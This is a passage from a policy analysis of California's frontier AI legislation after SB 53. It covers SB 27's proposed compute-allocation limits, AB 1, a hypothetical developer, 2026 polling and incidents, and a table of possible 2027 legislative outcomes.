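State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day as AB 1. It is about how fast companies develop AI, which SB 53 leaves entirely to them. According to Newsweek, the bill would require developers to publish a monthly report showing how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. An independent party would verify the figures.

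California's Office of Emergency Services could then limit the computing power a company uses for frontier research, require the company to devote a minimum share to reducing risks, and delay or limit its internal use of models that automate AI research. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, thinks the state might eventually be able to limit how quickly models' abilities grow.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, uses 60 percent of its computing power for research, 38 percent for customers and 2 percent for reducing risks. The office might cap research at 50 percent and require at least 5 percent for reducing risks. It might also delay the use of Lark 5 by Larkfield's 300 engineers if they were using it to automate the development of Lark 6. These powers alone would not stop Larkfield from selling Lark 5 with a weak filter, so SB 27 would add to a release standard without replacing it.

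Good limits would be hard to set. A company might relabel research as risk reduction, and some work, such as finding out why a model deceives people, may both advance research and reduce risk. If research were capped as a share of all computing, a company could do more of it by serving more customers. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, supports other parts of the bill but has doubts about such caps.

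Lawmakers also introduced SB 11, which would impose a moratorium. These bills show that SB 53 did not end the debate in California, but none is law yet, and the Legislature could weaken or reject all of them.

### What SB 53 contributed

A first law can help a later one by producing evidence, giving an agency responsibility for the problem, training expert staff and giving legislators a text to amend. SB 53 was weakest at producing evidence because it requires developers to report so little.

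That weakness became an argument for AB 1. Once the state said that the Hugging Face incident fell below the reporting threshold, legislators had a specific gap to close. Stanford Law School had predicted in January that if SB 53 failed, it would have "conveniently supplied the vocabulary for its own post-mortem". SB 53's terms, such as "critical safety incident" and "large frontier developer", let lawmakers say precisely what they wanted to change.

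The law also gave the Office of Emergency Services a role, so legislators could question the office about the incident and Newsom could ask it for recommendations. The office has hired at least one specialist in frontier AI policy. Newsom could have asked an agency with no experience of the subject instead, but that agency would probably have needed more time.

SB 53's most useful contribution to stronger rules has been a text that legislators can amend. AB 1 revises and renames SB 53, so its supporters don't have to persuade legislators again that the state should regulate frontier models or that companies should write safety frameworks. They can concentrate on who checks the frameworks and what happens when a model is dangerous.

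The sponsor of AB 1 proposed lower thresholds before the state's first yearly review, so SB 53's own update procedure mattered less.

Even if a transparency law makes a stronger one more likely, the stronger law could come too late. The Legislature can't begin work on AB 1 until more than fifteen months after SB 53's signing, and evaluators would start later still. Encode, an advocacy group, argued against delaying the RAISE Act by quoting a warning from California's own experts that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely".

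### SB 53 or the summer of 2026?

The incidents explain the timing of California's change of course better than SB 53 does. SB 53 was the same in June as in September, but the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's disclosure of similar incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation all happened in between. Kuang attributes Newsom's change of mind to the growing public alarm. Mowshowitz thinks SB 27 would have been far outside the range of acceptable ideas a year earlier, and that this range has been "overcome by events".

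Polls confirm that many people were worried. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC (October 2026) found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

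But support for regulation was already high before the incidents. A large majority of New Yorkers backed the RAISE Act in 2025, and its release ban was still dropped. The incidents may have mattered mainly because they made the subject urgent enough for politicians to act on opinions the public already held.

Company leaders also made it easier to support strict rules, since a governor can worry less about driving companies away when some of their leaders are asking for regulation. Several leaders endorsed Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown. In December Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, wrote that governments would need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027. Mowshowitz lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed AB 1 or SB 27, though they spoke for themselves.

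The incidents cannot explain Illinois's audit law, because Pritzker signed it ten days before Hugging Face announced its breach. Concern about AI had been growing since Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, but Illinois is still the clearest case of a state going beyond SB 53 before the summer's alarm.

Congress is a rough comparison. Its members learned about the same incidents but had no federal version of SB 53 to amend, and by early December they had passed no frontier safety law. This is consistent with the idea that a first law helps governments respond to a crisis, but it is weak evidence because Washington differs from California in many other ways. For example, President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

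Most plausibly, the incidents created the political will in California and SB 53 made it easier to act on. So far, the evidence weighs against the fear that legislators would consider the problem solved. But what happened in New York supports the fear that a weak law will become a model for weakening stronger bills. Federal preemption could do the most damage, because a single act of Congress could undo progress in every state.

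### What to watch in 2027

| Outcome in 2027 | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| California passes AB 1 with a duty to reduce serious dangers before release | SB 53 did not use up the will for stronger rules, and probably helped |
| California only expands reporting, and legislators argue that SB 53 is otherwise enough | Transparency took the place of stronger rules |
| New York brings back its release ban or requires audits | Copying SB 53 delayed stronger rules but did not prevent them |
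| Congress passes a disclosure law that blocks stricter state laws | The fear of a national ceiling was right |
| Congress sets binding safety standards and lets states go further | State laws helped to build a national minimum, or the incidents did |
| A state with no transparency law passes rules as strict as AB 1 | A first law is not necessary when the public is alarmed |

Legislators' reasons for passing or rejecting AB 1 will matter as much as the result. If they reject it because they think evaluators would cost too much, that is little evidence that SB 53 left them unwilling to do more. It would be stronger evidence if members who had worried about AI in 2025 now argued that California already had a law. Amendments could also turn AB 1 into a larger transparency law, if they kept the embedded evaluators but let companies release models whatever the evaluators found.

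Public attention could change too. If the first half of 2027 has no major incidents and AB 1 still passes in a strong form, SB 53 and the institutions around it will deserve more of the credit. If support for the bill disappears as soon as the news is quieter, the alarm of 2026 was probably the main reason for it.
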